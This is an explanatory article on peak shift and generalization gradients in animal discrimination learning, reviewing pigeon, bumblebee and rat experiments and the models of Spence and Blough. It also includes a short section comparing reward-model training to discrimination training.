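# Peak shift in discrimination learning and its bearing on supernormal responses and AI reward models

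## Generalization, discrimination training and peak shift

In peak shift, an animal that has learned to respond to a rewarded stimulus and not to a similar unrewarded one responds most strongly to a third stimulus. This third stimulus did not appear in training, and it lies further from the unrewarded stimulus than the rewarded one does. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1950s, at first mostly in pigeons. It has since come up in discussions of why some animals prefer an exaggerated imitation to the real thing, and whether machine-learning systems trained on examples of good and bad output give their highest scores to something outside those examples.

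A hypothetical pigeon is trained to peck a disc that can light up in different colours. Pecking brings grain every so often when the disc is green (550 nanometres), but never when it is slightly yellower (560 nanometres). After some days the pigeon pecks often at the green light and hardly at all at the yellower one. The experimenter then stops the food and shows the bird a range of colours. It pecks most at a light of about 540 nanometres, which is greener than either of the training lights. These numbers are close to those from Hanson's experiment with real pigeons, which Livesey and McLaren (2009) name as the original demonstration of peak shift.

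### The basic terms

Psychologists write S+ for the stimulus paired with a reward and S− for the one paired with nothing or with something unpleasant. For the imagined pigeon, S+ is the 550-nanometre light and S− is the 560-nanometre light. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity* (Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues, 2016), a review of tests of animal mood, lists consequences for S− that range from a smaller or bitter-tasting reward to a mild electric shock or a plastic bag swaying in front of the animal.

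Generalization means responding to a new stimulus because it resembles a familiar one. Without it, training would be nearly useless, since no stimulus is ever repeated exactly. A sniffer dog trained on one sample of an explosive has to alert to other samples too, even though the odour changes with age, place of manufacture and the other contents of the suitcase, as Caldicott, Pike and colleagues (2024) explain in *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*.

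To measure generalization, an experimenter varies a stimulus along one dimension and plots how strongly the animal responds at each point, producing a curve called the generalization gradient. In *Avian Visual Cognition*, Blough describes a standard example from Guttman and Kalish (1956). They trained pigeons to peck at a 550-nanometre light by occasionally rewarding the pecks with food. They then stopped the food and repeatedly showed the birds 11 wavelengths between 490 and 610 nanometres in random order. The average number of pecks peaked at 550 and fell off on both sides. Among the other wavelengths, the birds pecked most at 560 and least at 490. A narrower gradient means that the animal distinguishes more sharply between stimuli and generalizes less.

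Those pigeons had an S+ but no S− on the colour scale. With S+ alone, the generalization gradient is roughly symmetrical and peaks at S+. Discrimination training adds an S− on one side. Responding then falls off steeply towards the S−, and the peak may move from S+ to a value farther from the S−, a displacement called peak shift.

This definition implies three conditions. First, S+ and S− must be fairly similar. Caldicott and colleagues report that the shift gets smaller as the animal perceives a greater difference between them. Second, S− must lie on only one side of S+. If there is an S− on each side, the standard account predicts that their effects cancel and the peak stays at S+, which is why the conditioning study *When time matters* predicted no shift for its own design. Third, the test must include stimuli beyond S+. Tests of animal mood usually present ambiguous stimuli between S+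 and S−, which would miss a shifted peak, so Roelofs and colleagues suggest adding some from outside that range.

Peak shift also requires a scale on which stimuli can be ordered by their distance from S−. Wavelength and loudness are such scales. Caldicott and colleagues find no agreed measure of how similar two odours are, so smell does not yet have an obvious dimension along which to look for a displaced peak.

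Behavioural contrast is a different effect that often appears in the same experiments. Suppose a pigeon earns grain about every three minutes under a red light and equally often under a green one, and the experimenter then cuts the grain under the green light to once every six minutes. The bird will typically peck more under the red light, although nothing about the red light has changed. *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast* (Killeen, 2014) calls this positive contrast. Giving grain more often under the green light tends to reduce pecking under the red, which is negative contrast. In discrimination training, one stimulus (S−) brings no reward, and the relevant contrast is the rise in responding to S+ once the animal has encountered S−.

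Contrast concerns how much the animal responds to S+, while peak shift concerns where along the scale it responds most, and one can occur without the other. In *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*, Gray (1970) taught pigeons to peck at a vertical line and ignore one tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees. He found behavioural contrast, but none of these birds showed a peak shift. A test for peak shift should therefore compare responses to a new light and to S+ in the same test, after discrimination training. If a bird pecks at the new light more than it ever pecked at S+ before S− was introduced, contrast alone could explain the increase.

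A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one, as when a gull prefers a dummy egg to its own. The term comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural settings, but its popular use is much looser. An article in The Scientist applies it to sugary drinks, huge-eyed stuffed animals and "diatribes about menacing enemies". Neither training nor an S− is part of the definition, and whether peak shift explains such preferences is disputed.

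### Responding, responding more, and responding without limit

"The animal responded to something it had never seen" can describe three quite different results, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest of these is plain generalization. The pigeon pecks at 540 nanometres, though less than at 550. Resemblance to S+ can explain this, but resemblance alone cannot explain a stronger response than S+ itself produces. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that nothing can be more similar to S+ than S+ itself, so if only similarity to S+ mattered, any change to it would weaken the response.

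Peak shift is a stronger effect because the new stimulus draws more responding than S+. However, Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, stress that responding usually declines again for stimuli that differ enough from both training stimuli. The imagined pigeon pecks more at 540 than at 550, but it would not peck even more at 490. They interpret the decline as a sign that the animal is still generalizing by physical similarity, with a learned bias towards somewhat exaggerated versions of S+.

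In the remaining case, called an open-ended gradient, responding keeps rising to the edge of the tested range. This happens most often when the stimulus varies in intensity. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss, rats were rewarded for responding to noise at either 78 or 87 decibels, but not at the other level. In both groups, responding rose in the direction from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one. The group rewarded at 78 decibels responded more as the noise got quieter, so the rats were not just reacting to loudness.

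A small calculation shows how such a gradient can arise. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe a stimulus by the activity it causes in each receptor of a sense organ, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying their activities receptor by receptor and adding up the products. Their index of responding to a stimulus s is its overlap with S+ minus its overlap with S−:

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

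If an organ has two receptors, and S− drives both to 0.4 while S+ drives both to 0.6, the index is 0.2 times the sum of the receptors' activities. It is 0.16 for S−, 0.24 for S+ and 0.32 for a new stimulus that drives both receptors to 0.8. The index is limited only by the receptors' maximum activity, at which it reaches 0.40. It only ranks the stimuli, so a larger value predicts more responding but not how much more.

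In *A century of generalization*, a later review of psychological and ethological work, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) relate the shape of the gradient to the kind of dimension. Stimuli on an intensity dimension, such as loudness, differ in how much they stimulate the sense organ. Gradients on these dimensions are often open-ended, and some new stimuli draw considerably more responding than the familiar ones. Stimuli on a rearrangement dimension, such as hue, spread a constant amount of stimulation differently over the receptors. Gradients on these dimensions peak close to the familiar stimuli, and the peak is not much higher than the response to them.

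No experimenter can observe a gradient rising "without limit", and it may peak just past the last stimulus tested. Lee and Livesey raise this possibility for people, who often produce open-ended gradients. People may work out a rule such as "the darker one" and find it easiest to apply at the extremes, or they may generalize so broadly that the peak lies at or beyond the end of the range. The gradient alone does not show which explanation is correct.

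### Classifiers, logits and reward models

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, for instance a photograph to "cat" or "dog". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rule by running the program on many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels.

The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference z between the logits, and the class with the higher logit has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A difference of 2 gives about 88%, 4 gives about 98%, and 10 gives about 99.995%. The probability therefore levels off just below one, while the logit can keep growing.

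In the simplest kind of classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the input's measurements plus a constant. The index for the two-receptor organ has the same form, with both weights equal to 0.2. Such a score rises steadily, without a peak, as an input moves away from one class and past the other. Most classifiers now are neural networks with many layers, whose scores can change slope and reverse direction, so we can't infer from the simple case how they behave far from their training data.

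A reward model is a network that takes in a question and an answer and gives the answer a single number. To train one, developers usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Training then adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. In the usual form, with r for the score, the model's probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

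P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the two-class formula with the difference between scores in place of the difference between logits. Training depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. The model can widen the gap by raising the preferred answer's score or lowering the other's. Developers then use the finished reward model to train a second model to write answers that score highly.

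Training a reward model resembles discrimination training. The preferred answer corresponds to S+, the rejected answer to S−, and the model learns a difference between them. A close laboratory parallel is a task in which an animal or a person learns a separate correct response for each of two stimuli. Lee and Livesey point out that each stimulus then serves as the S− for the other, and the theory predicts a peak shift at both ends.

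The analogy is imperfect. Two lights can differ in wavelength alone, while two answers differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else at once, and answers, like smells, have no agreed scale. A reward model also learns from many pairs, and the rejected answers may lie on every side of the preferred ones. If people reject answers for being too short about as often as for being too long, the case looks like an S+ with an S− on either side, where theory predicts no shift. If they nearly always reject the shorter answer, the S− lies on one side, and the score might well keep rising for answers longer than any that people approved. Gray reports that Honig, in 1962, found no peak shift in pigeons that saw S+ and S− side by side, which is how people compare two answers. The reward model, however, scores each answer separately, so it is hard to say which procedure is the better match.

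### Three questions for the evidence

A test that includes the rewarded example (S+) and one stimulus beyond it can be enough to show whether the response rises past S+. For a classifier, the equivalent of the stimulus beyond S+ is an input further from the other class than any training example, and for a reward model it is an answer more extreme than any that people preferred.

If the response does rise, the size of the rise can be described by how far out the strongest response lies and by how much stronger it is than the response to S+. Both depend on the choice of scale. Blough warns that equal steps in wavelength need not be equal steps for the pigeon, and that half as many pecks does not mean half as similar. The psychologist Roger Shepard had to compress the wavelength scale around 570 nanometres to give pigeons' gradients from different training colours a common shape. Logits raise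 a similar difficulty, because a rise from 4 to 10 looks large on the logit scale but adds less than two percentage points of probability.

A learner that responds most strongly to an extreme stimulus may not seek it out. In the test, the pigeon pecks at whatever light the experimenter shows it, and a reward model scores whatever answer it receives. Neither has to find or make the stimulus that would draw its strongest response. Hard pecking at 540 nanometres does not show that the pigeon would leave a 550-nanometre light to find a greener one. To test that, the experimenter would have to let the bird change the colour. The second model in the training arrangement above does produce answers, and training pushes it towards those that score well, which is a kind of search. The argument that trained AI systems would come to favour things far outside their training data requires some kind of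 search as well as a rising score.

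## Peak shift in animal experiments

### Hanson's pigeons

Hanson's experiment on peak shift, published in full in 1959, used five groups of pigeons. All learned to peck at a 550-nanometre light (S+) for occasional food. Four groups also had an S−, at 555, 560, 570 and 590 nanometres respectively, and the control group had none. Hanson then stopped the food and showed every bird a range of wavelengths to see which it pecked at most.

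The control birds pecked most at 550 nanometres. In the groups with an S−, the peak moved towards shorter wavelengths, away from the S−, and it moved further when the S− was close to 550. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) describes how birds trained with an S− of 560 strongly preferred 540 over 550 and pecked much less at 530 and below. The control birds, which had no S−, pecked less at 540 than at 550, so a general preference for 540-nanometre light can't explain the shift.

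The birds trained with an S− also pecked more at their peak than the control birds did at theirs. Behavioural contrast probably explains some of that difference, so comparing the new light with S+ in the same birds is more informative.

Weiss and Weissman (1992), in *Generalization peak shift for autoshaped and operant key pecks*, give figures for that comparison. They trained pigeons in one of two ways to tell a 528-nanometre light from a 540-nanometre one. For the "operant" group, pecking at the S+ light sometimes produced grain, as in Hanson's experiment. For the "autoshaped" group, grain sometimes arrived while the S+ light was on, whether or not the bird pecked, and pigeons trained this way still start pecking at the light. Training continued until each bird pecked at least ten times as much at S+ as at S−.

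In the test, again without food, every bird in both groups pecked most at a wavelength beyond S+, on the side away from S−. The autoshaped birds' peak rates were 24.5 to 64.9 pecks a minute, 33% to 80% above their rates to the training stimuli.

The autoshaped group also shows that peak shift doesn't depend on rewarding the bird for its pecks, which might lead it to work harder wherever a reward seems most likely. These birds had learned only that one light went with grain and the other didn't, and their peak still shifted. Weiss and Weissman note that earlier researchers had rarely reported a peak shift with this kind of training, and never so consistently.

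### Other animals and other stimuli

Much of the evidence for peak shift comes from pigeons pecking at coloured lights, but the effect also occurs with other tasks and stimuli. Blough (1973) found it when pigeons chose between two responses, one for each training stimulus. Wills and Mackintosh (1998) built an artificial dimension from patterns of small abstract shapes, whose arrangement and frequency changed gradually from one pattern to the next. Livesey and McLaren report that pigeons' gradients on this dimension also had a shifted peak. This is useful because nothing in a pigeon's eye is tuned to such patterns the way its receptors are tuned to wavelengths.

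In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that patterns of generalization are much the same across insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both light and sound, and for behaviours as different as feeding and finding a direction. Their conclusion concerns generalization as a whole, so it doesn't imply that researchers have demonstrated a clear peak shift in every group with both light and sound. Some demonstrations of peak shift are also much weaker than Hanson's.

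In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) used bumblebees to study apparent optimism in animals, meaning a greater readiness to approach an ambiguous stimulus after a pleasant event. Their artificial flowers came in six colours, labelled A to F, running from green to blue in steps that bees should see as roughly equal. Flowers of colour C held sugar water (S+) and flowers of colour F held plain water (S−). A and B therefore lay beyond S+, on the side away from S−, while D and E lay between the two training colours.

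Once a bee had learned the difference, Strang and Muth gave it 24 flowers, four of each colour, all holding plain water, and counted its first 20 choices. The bees visited B about as often as C. The p-value for the difference between the two colours was 0.950 for the control bees and 0.685 for bees given a drop of strong sugar water just before the test. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no preference, so these high values are no evidence that the bees preferred B.

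Strang and Muth call this a relatively weak peak shift because B shared the peak with C. The stricter definition requires the strongest response to be to the new stimulus, and the experiment didn't detect that. It could have missed a small preference, since it had only 16 control bees and 15 in the other group, and each bee made 20 choices among six colours. It also differed from Hanson's experiment in ways that might matter. S− was three steps from S+, and the bees could see all the colours at once, whereas a pigeon normally sees one light at a time.

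Bees that received the drop of sugar water visited the in-between colour D more often than the control bees did, and they tended to visit B less. Strang and Muth then ran two more experiments, one without any S− and one with the training colours closer together. They report that the difference between the two groups disappeared when the peak shift did. If they are right, the position of the peak depends on what has just happened to the animal as well as on its training.

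### The distance between S+ and S−

In Hanson's experiment, the peak moved further when S− was close to S+ than when it was distant. The relevant distance is presumably the one the animal perceives, rather than the physical difference in nanometres or degrees. A practical way to measure perceived distance is to train an animal with S+ alone and then test how much it responds to the stimulus that will later serve as S−. If it responds nearly as much as it does to S+, the two stimuli are close for that animal.

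In his master's thesis, *An Experimental Study of By-products of Successive Discrimination Learning in the Pigeon*, Damron (1974) measured distance in this way. He trained pigeons to peck at a vertical amber line but not at one tilted 30 or 60 degrees to the right. A successful peck gave a bird 2.5 or 5 seconds of access to food, depending on its group, so some birds lost more than others when the tilted line appeared. Each of these four groups had five birds, as did a control group.

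Damron found a shift of the gradient as a whole, but no peak shift. Suppose a bird pecks 100 times at the vertical line (S+), 80 times at a line tilted slightly left and 40 times at one tilted slightly right, toward S−. Its responding still peaks at S+, but it pecks more on the side away from S−. In Damron's experiment, the size of this asymmetry depended on how far apart the S+ and S− lines were and on how much food the birds lost during S−.

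An S− can therefore distort the gradient without moving its peak, so a failure to find peak shift isn't evidence that the S− had no effect. The bumblebees' equal visits to B and C look like something between such a distortion and a true peak shift.

The useful distance between S+ and S− probably has a lower limit as well. An animal that can't tell the two apart can't learn from their difference, so its peak should not shift. When Strang and Muth brought their training colours closer together, they allowed for either a larger or a smaller shift.

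Some support for a middle range comes from a related effect called dimensional contrast. The experimenter rewards pecking at every wavelength on one side of a border and at none on the other, and continues the rewards throughout. The birds peck most at a rewarded wavelength somewhat nearer to the border than the furthest one. Hinson and Higa (1989), in *Stimulus variation and dimensional contrast*, conclude from their own and earlier work that the effect doesn't appear if the discrimination is too hard or too easy for the birds. They also warn that nobody had clearly shown dimensional contrast and peak shift to have the same causes, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

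### How long the training lasts

Peak shift can be temporary. In the 1960s the psychologist Herbert Terrace tested pigeons after 15 sessions of discrimination training and found shifted peaks and lopsided gradients. He continued the training for 60 sessions and tested again. The peak had returned to S+, but the gradients were still lopsided. In another experiment, birds tested only after 60 sessions showed neither a shifted peak nor a lopsided gradient.

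Behavioural contrast faded with long training too. In the abstract of his 1966 paper, which the Behaviorist Book Club reprints, Terrace suggests that both effects are by-products of an emotional reaction to holding back a response, and that they disappear as the emotion wears off. Whether or not he is right, a study that finds no peak shift may have tested its animals after the shift had faded, and a large shift found in another study might have faded with more training.

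Dimensional contrast similarly appears early in training and then shrinks, and both changes happen faster when the discrimination is easy. Hinson and Higa mention that its disappearance may only reflect a limit of the measurements. If birds already peck as fast as they can at all the rewarded stimuli, their peck rates can't show a difference between those stimuli. The same could in principle happen with peak shift, although it would be an odd coincidence if birds in an unrewarded test all pecked at top speed.

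### Learning without errors

In ordinary discrimination training, a pigeon pecks at S− many times before it stops. Psychologists call these unrewarded pecks errors, and Terrace found a way to nearly eliminate them, described in *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"* (1963). The experimenter introduces S− early, before the bird has had much practice with S+. At first S− is dimmer than S+ and appears more briefly, as well as being a different colour. The experimenter then gradually increases its brightness and duration until only the colour difference remains. A bird trained this way hardly ever pecks at S−.

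According to Terrace, birds that learned without errors showed neither peak shift nor behavioural contrast. Birds trained in the usual way flapped their wings and turned away in response to S−, but the errorless learners did not. When he gave tranquillizers to both groups, only the birds that had made errors started pecking at S− again. Terrace inferred that S− becomes unpleasant because the animal has responded to it without reward, and that this unpleasantness shifts the peak.

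Grusec (1968), whose experiment Damron describes, tested the idea with two groups of pigeons learning to distinguish two wavelengths. The group trained in the standard way showed a large peak shift, while the errorless group showed almost no shift. Grusec then gave half the birds in each group electric shocks during S−, regardless of what they did, and tested all the birds again. The shocked birds in the errorless group now showed a substantial peak shift, and those in the standard group showed a larger shift than before. The gradients of the unshocked birds barely changed.

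Errorless training removed most of the shift, as Terrace had said. But shocks brought it back in birds that had made hardly any errors, so errors can't be necessary for it. Training with errors and shocks both give the animal some reason to avoid the S−.

Other results fit Terrace's account less well. If errors make S− unpleasant, more errors should make it more unpleasant. Rilling, Kramer and Richards (1973) gave pigeons a second key that switched S− off for a short time, and counted how often the birds used it. They varied how early S− appeared and whether it was introduced suddenly or gradually. The correlation between a bird's errors and its escapes from S− was +0.06, which is close to zero. Damron adds that Terrace himself later failed to find a relationship between the number of errors and the by-products of discrimination training, and suggested that birds might differ in how well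 they tolerate frustration.

S− may also be less neutral after errorless training than Terrace believed. He found flat gradients around it, which would mean the birds had learned nothing special about that colour. But his test used no food, and the birds pecked so little that a dip at S− could hardly have shown. When other experimenters repeated the test with occasional food to keep the birds pecking, most errorless birds pecked least at S−. These birds had evidently learned to hold back at S− despite making few errors.

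These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the later test examined the bottom of the gradient, around S−, while Terrace and Grusec reported on the peak near S+. A bird could well learn to avoid S−, but not strongly or broadly enough to move the peak. The evidence on the peak still suggests that errorless training greatly reduces the shift, but it comes from few experiments, and the most informative of them used shocks, which are not part of ordinary training.

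Terrace argued that peak shift doesn't require S− to go unrewarded, and that anything that reduces responding during S− is enough, even if the animal gets just as much food. To test this, he required birds to wait for a set time between pecks in one of the two lights, and a peck that came too soon restarted the clock. He found peak shift and contrast, but only in birds that already had a habit of pecking fast. Damron points out that those birds would have missed many rewards before they learned to slow down, so for a while they got less food in that light than in the other. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of pecking less from the effect of getting less food.

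### An S− on both sides

Two S− stimuli, one on each side of S+, should cancel each other's effect on the peak. *When time matters* used this arrangement in experiments on people, with an aqua rectangle as S+ and two S− rectangles equally far from it in hue, one greener and one bluer.

The two shifts cancel only if the S− stimuli on either side of S+ have equal effects. If the animal perceived one S− as closer to S+, or if one came with a shock while the other only came without food, there would be no reason to expect the peak to stay at S+. Equal steps in hue or wavelength aren't necessarily equal steps for the animal, so an experimenter can't guarantee balance just by measuring the stimuli. For animals, the prediction that the shifts will cancel rests more on inference from experiments with one S− than on direct tests with two.

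### How far the peak moves

In Hanson's birds trained with 550 and 560 nanometres, pecking was highest at 540. The peak had moved by about 10 nanometres, the difference between the two training lights. This figure is approximate because, if pecking is lower at 530 and 550 than at 540, a smooth curve through the points could peak anywhere between 530 and 550. The experiment does establish that pecking stopped increasing a short way below 550 nanometres.

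This fits Ghirlanda and Enquist's conclusion that, on rearrangement dimensions such as hue, the peak stays close to the familiar stimuli and is not much higher than the response to them. They add that a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve fits such gradients better than the exponential curve many psychologists had proposed. A Gaussian gradient is rounded at the familiar stimulus rather than sharply pointed like an exponential one, so responding falls only slightly when a stimulus differs a little from the familiar one.

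Ghirlanda and Enquist's phrase "not much higher" is slightly at odds with Weiss and Weissman's results for pigeons, which also concerned hue and showed peaks as much as 80% above the response to the training stimuli. That is a large rise by the standards of most animal experiments. Ghirlanda and Enquist were comparing hue with intensity, so their phrase is best read as relative to intensity. A peak's height is separate from its position, and animals can strongly prefer a stimulus that is close to S+.

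The distance may also depend on what else the animal has learned about the dimension. In one of their experiments on dimensional contrast, Hinson and Higa kept the unrewarded wavelengths the same and changed the rewarded ones. When the rewarded wavelengths ran from 596 to 608 nanometres, three pigeons pecked most at about 600. When the range extended to 616, the peak moved to about 608. In a companion experiment with four other birds, they kept the rewarded wavelengths the same and moved the unrewarded ones further away, and the peak hardly changed. These birds had earned food at every wavelength on the rewarded side, so their peak did not fall on an unfamiliar stimulus. But the result suggests that a learner trained on a wide range of rewarded stimuli may respond most at a different point from one trained on a single S+.

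### Louder, quieter, brighter

Gradients on intensity dimensions are more often open-ended. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* illustrates this mainly with data from Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) on rats trained with noises of 78 and 87 decibels.

The two noises differed by 9 decibels. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, so the louder noise carried about eight times as much power. Receptor activity also grows roughly with the logarithm of intensity, so equal steps in decibels are closer to equal steps for the ear than equal steps in power are.

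The rats rewarded at 87 decibels responded more as the noise got louder, and those rewarded at 78 decibels responded more as it got quieter, but neither trend can continue indefinitely. Below a certain level a rat hears nothing, so its responding must either drop before that point or be highest in silence, where the noise can get no quieter. At the loud end, the ear's receptors reach their maximum activity, and very loud noise is painful.

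In an experiment on brightness, the range of intensities tested seemed to affect whether a peak appeared. Ernst, Engberg and Thomas (1971), in *On the form of stimulus generalization curves for visual intensity*, trained twelve pigeons to peck at a light of one intensity (S+) but not at a light of the same colour at another intensity (S−). All twelve then responded most to an intensity beyond S+ on the side away from S−. For six of the birds, the test included only three intensities beyond S+. Four of these had a peak within the tested range, while the other two pecked most at the last intensity, so their gradients looked open-ended. The other six birds were tested over a wider range, and all of them showed a peak.

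Ernst and colleagues concluded that, when tested over a wide enough range, gradients for visual intensity have the same peaked form as gradients for wavelength or line angle. If that held generally, the contrast between intensity and rearrangement dimensions would arise largely because experimenters had tested too narrow a range of intensities.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Different birds took the wider test, so nobody saw an open-ended gradient become a peaked one in the same animal. Only two of the twelve birds had open-ended gradients, and if the range of the test had made no difference, both would still have been in the narrow-range group about 23% of the time by chance. The better evidence is that ten of the twelve pigeons had a peak on an intensity dimension, including all six whose test went far enough out to give a peak a fair chance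 of appearing.

Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that intensity gradients don't always keep rising. They see the rising gradient as the basic form, and argue that real animals' other experiences, some learned and some inherited, sometimes reduce responding at the extremes. Ernst and colleagues instead see the peak as the normal form and the open-ended gradient as a result of testing too little. Comparing pigeons' pecks at lights with rats' responses to noise can't settle the disagreement, because the species, the sense and the range all differ. A fair test would train one species on both kinds of dimension and test equally far beyond S+ on each, with distance measured by how well the animals tell the stimuli apart.

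### Reading a narrow test

Suppose a bird gives 100 responses to S+, and then 120, 135 and 140 to three stimuli at increasing distances beyond it. An experimenter who stops there has good evidence that the maximum lies beyond S+, on the side away from S−, and that it is at least about 40% higher than the response to S+. But the experimenter doesn't know where the maximum is. The shrinking increases suggest that a peak is near, but the same numbers would also fit a gradient that levels off and stays level. If two more stimuli, farther out, drew 130 and 90 responses, the results would show ordinary peak shift.

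If responding rises and then clearly falls within the tested range, there is a peak, and a wider test would be unlikely to eliminate it. If responding is still rising at the last stimulus, the experimenter can conclude only that any peak lies at or beyond that stimulus.

Widening the range of test stimuli also has drawbacks. Animals usually get no food during these tests, so each added stimulus means more unrewarded responding. A wider range also shows the animal more of the dimension than training did, which may change how it responds. In people, Livesey and McLaren found gradients that had a shifted peak early in the test but lost it as the test went on.

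Responding can also fall far from S+ for reasons that have little to do with what the animal learned. A pigeon may peck less at a very dim light because it can barely see it, and less at a very bright one because the glare bothers it. To distinguish these effects from a real limit on generalization, an experimenter would need a second group trained in the opposite direction, as with the rats, or a control group trained without an S− and tested over the same wide range. If the control birds avoided the extreme stimulus just as strongly, the drop would be little evidence about peak shift.

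## Theories of why the peak moves

Few experimenters have tested animals with stimuli far beyond S+, so it is unclear how an animal would respond there. Some theories of peak shift imply that responding dies away in that region, while others imply that it keeps growing until the sense organ reaches its maximum response.

Most of the worked examples here use two of Hanson's lights, 550 nanometres as S+ and 560 as S−. They also use a width of 15 nanometres for how broadly a pigeon generalizes. That width gives reasonable curves, but it is a guess, and the results depend on it.

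### Spence's two gradients

A 1937 theory by the psychologist Kenneth Spence predicted the shift that Hanson found two decades later (Dunsmoor and LaBar, 2013). In this theory, reward at S+ builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. The lack of reward at S− builds a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, which spreads around S− in the same way. How much the animal responds to any stimulus depends on the excitation minus the inhibition at that stimulus.

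Suppose both curves are Gaussian with a standard deviation of w, and inhibition is k times as strong as excitation. The net tendency to respond at wavelength x is then

V(x) = exp(−(x − 550)²/2w²) − k·exp(−(x − 560)²/2w²)

With w = 15 and k = 0.5, excitation at S+ is 1.00 and inhibition spreading from S− is 0.40, so the net value is 0.60. At 545 nanometres, excitation is 0.95 and inhibition is 0.30, so the net value rises to 0.64. At 540 it is back to about 0.60. The peak therefore lies near 545, although the animal has never been rewarded at that wavelength.

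The shift depends on the rounded top of the Gaussian, because a small step from S+ in the direction away from S− barely reduces excitation but sharply reduces inhibition. With pointed exponential curves, and inhibition no stronger than excitation, the peak would not move.

The theory only partly predicts how the shift depends on the distance between S+ and S−. With k at 0.5, an S− at 590 nanometres moves the peak by only about half a nanometre, which fits Hanson's finding that distant S− lights have little effect. But an S− at 555 moves it by about 3.8 nanometres, less than the 4.8 for an S− at 560, whereas Hanson found that closer pairs gave larger shifts. Matching his results requires stronger inhibition when the two lights are closer. Raising k to 0.8 for the 555 light, for example, increases its shift to about 8.4 nanometres.

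The value of k would plausibly rise as S− gets closer to S+, because a light that closely resembles S+ draws a lot of pecking at first, and suppressing it takes more inhibition. If training continues until the net tendency at S− is exactly zero, k has to equal the excitation that reaches S−, which is 0.95 at 555 nanometres, 0.80 at 560 and only 0.03 at 590. The predicted shifts then fall steadily as the distance between S+ and S− grows, as Hanson's did. The same reasoning could explain Grusec's results with pigeons, since shocks during S− would increase k, and errorless training, which gives the bird little pecking to suppress, would keep it low.

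Far from both training lights, the two curves and their difference approach zero. The net tendency is about 0.03 at 510 nanometres and almost zero at 490. Spence's theory therefore predicts a limited preference for new stimuli and no response to stimuli farther away.

On the other side of S−, the difference falls below zero, reaching its lowest point near 580 nanometres in this example. The animal should therefore respond least to a light beyond S−, but an ordinary test can't show this, because a bird that has stopped pecking at S− can't peck any less at 580. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe a 1965 experiment in which Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths from 510 to 600 nanometres, which raised responding along the whole range. He then trained them to distinguish 550 from 560. Averaged over six birds, responding was lowest beyond S−, on the side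 away from S+.

The height of the peak is a more serious difficulty. Subtracting inhibition from excitation can only lower the peak. In the example, the peak height should be 0.64 for birds trained with an S− and 1.00 for control birds, but Hanson found a higher peak in the birds trained with an S−. Behavioural contrast would have to increase their responding by more than half just to make the two peaks equal.

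In *Stimulus Control and Performance*, Staddon explains contrast by competition for time. A hungry pigeon in a test box divides its time between pecking for food and other activities, such as pacing or turning away. Once S− signals that no food is coming, the bird can do those other things while S− is on. They then compete less with pecking when S+ returns, so the bird pecks more. If the extra time also increases pecking at lights that resemble S+, contrast would raise the whole gradient without moving the peak.

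Other experiments that Staddon reviews suggest that the loss of food matters more than the drop in pecking. When experimenters fed pigeons for going six seconds without a peck in one light, the birds stopped pecking in that light but did not peck more in the other. Contrast may well explain the height of Hanson's peaks, which Spence's subtraction does not produce.

Ghirlanda and Enquist raise two further objections. Combining bell-shaped curves can't produce the open-ended gradients that often appear on intensity dimensions. Simple addition fails when an animal has more than one S+. In 1957 Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for responding to two wavelengths 10 nanometres apart and found a single peak between them, only slightly higher than the response to either. Adding two Gaussians of width 15 nanometres predicts a response at that point about 1.9 times the peak after training with one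 S+.

### Correcting errors element by element

Blough's 1975 model keeps the idea of spreading excitation and inhibition but derives their strength from a learning rule. In the model, a light activates many small elements inside the animal, some more strongly than others. Lights of similar wavelength activate many of the same elements, so what the animal learns about one partly applies to the other.

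In a simplified version, each element i has a weight wᵢ, which learning can make positive or negative. A stimulus activates the element by an amount aᵢ, and the response V is the sum of all the activations multiplied by their weights. After each trial, the weights change according to

Δwᵢ = β·aᵢ·(λ − V)

Here β is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and λ is 1 if reward came and 0 if it didn't. The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. The more active an element was on the trial, the more its weight changes. The weight goes up after an unexpected reward and down when an expected reward doesn't come.

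Early in training, rewards at S+ raise the weights of the elements it activates. S− activates many of the same elements, so the animal responds to S− as well, gets no reward, and the weights of these shared elements fall. This weakens the response to S+, and further rewards at S+ then raise the weights of its elements again. The highest weights end up on elements that S+ activates and S− hardly activates. A light slightly beyond S+, on the side away from S−, activates more of these elements and so draws a stronger response than S+ does.

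If activation has a Gaussian spread, such that the overlap between two lights also has a width of 15 nanometres, training eventually leads to

V(x) = [G(x − 550) − g·G(x − 560)]/(1 − g²)

where G(u) = exp(−u²/2w²) and g = G(10), about 0.80. This is Spence's subtraction with k = g, and with everything scaled up so that the response is exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−. The peak falls near 542 nanometres, at a height of 1.33.

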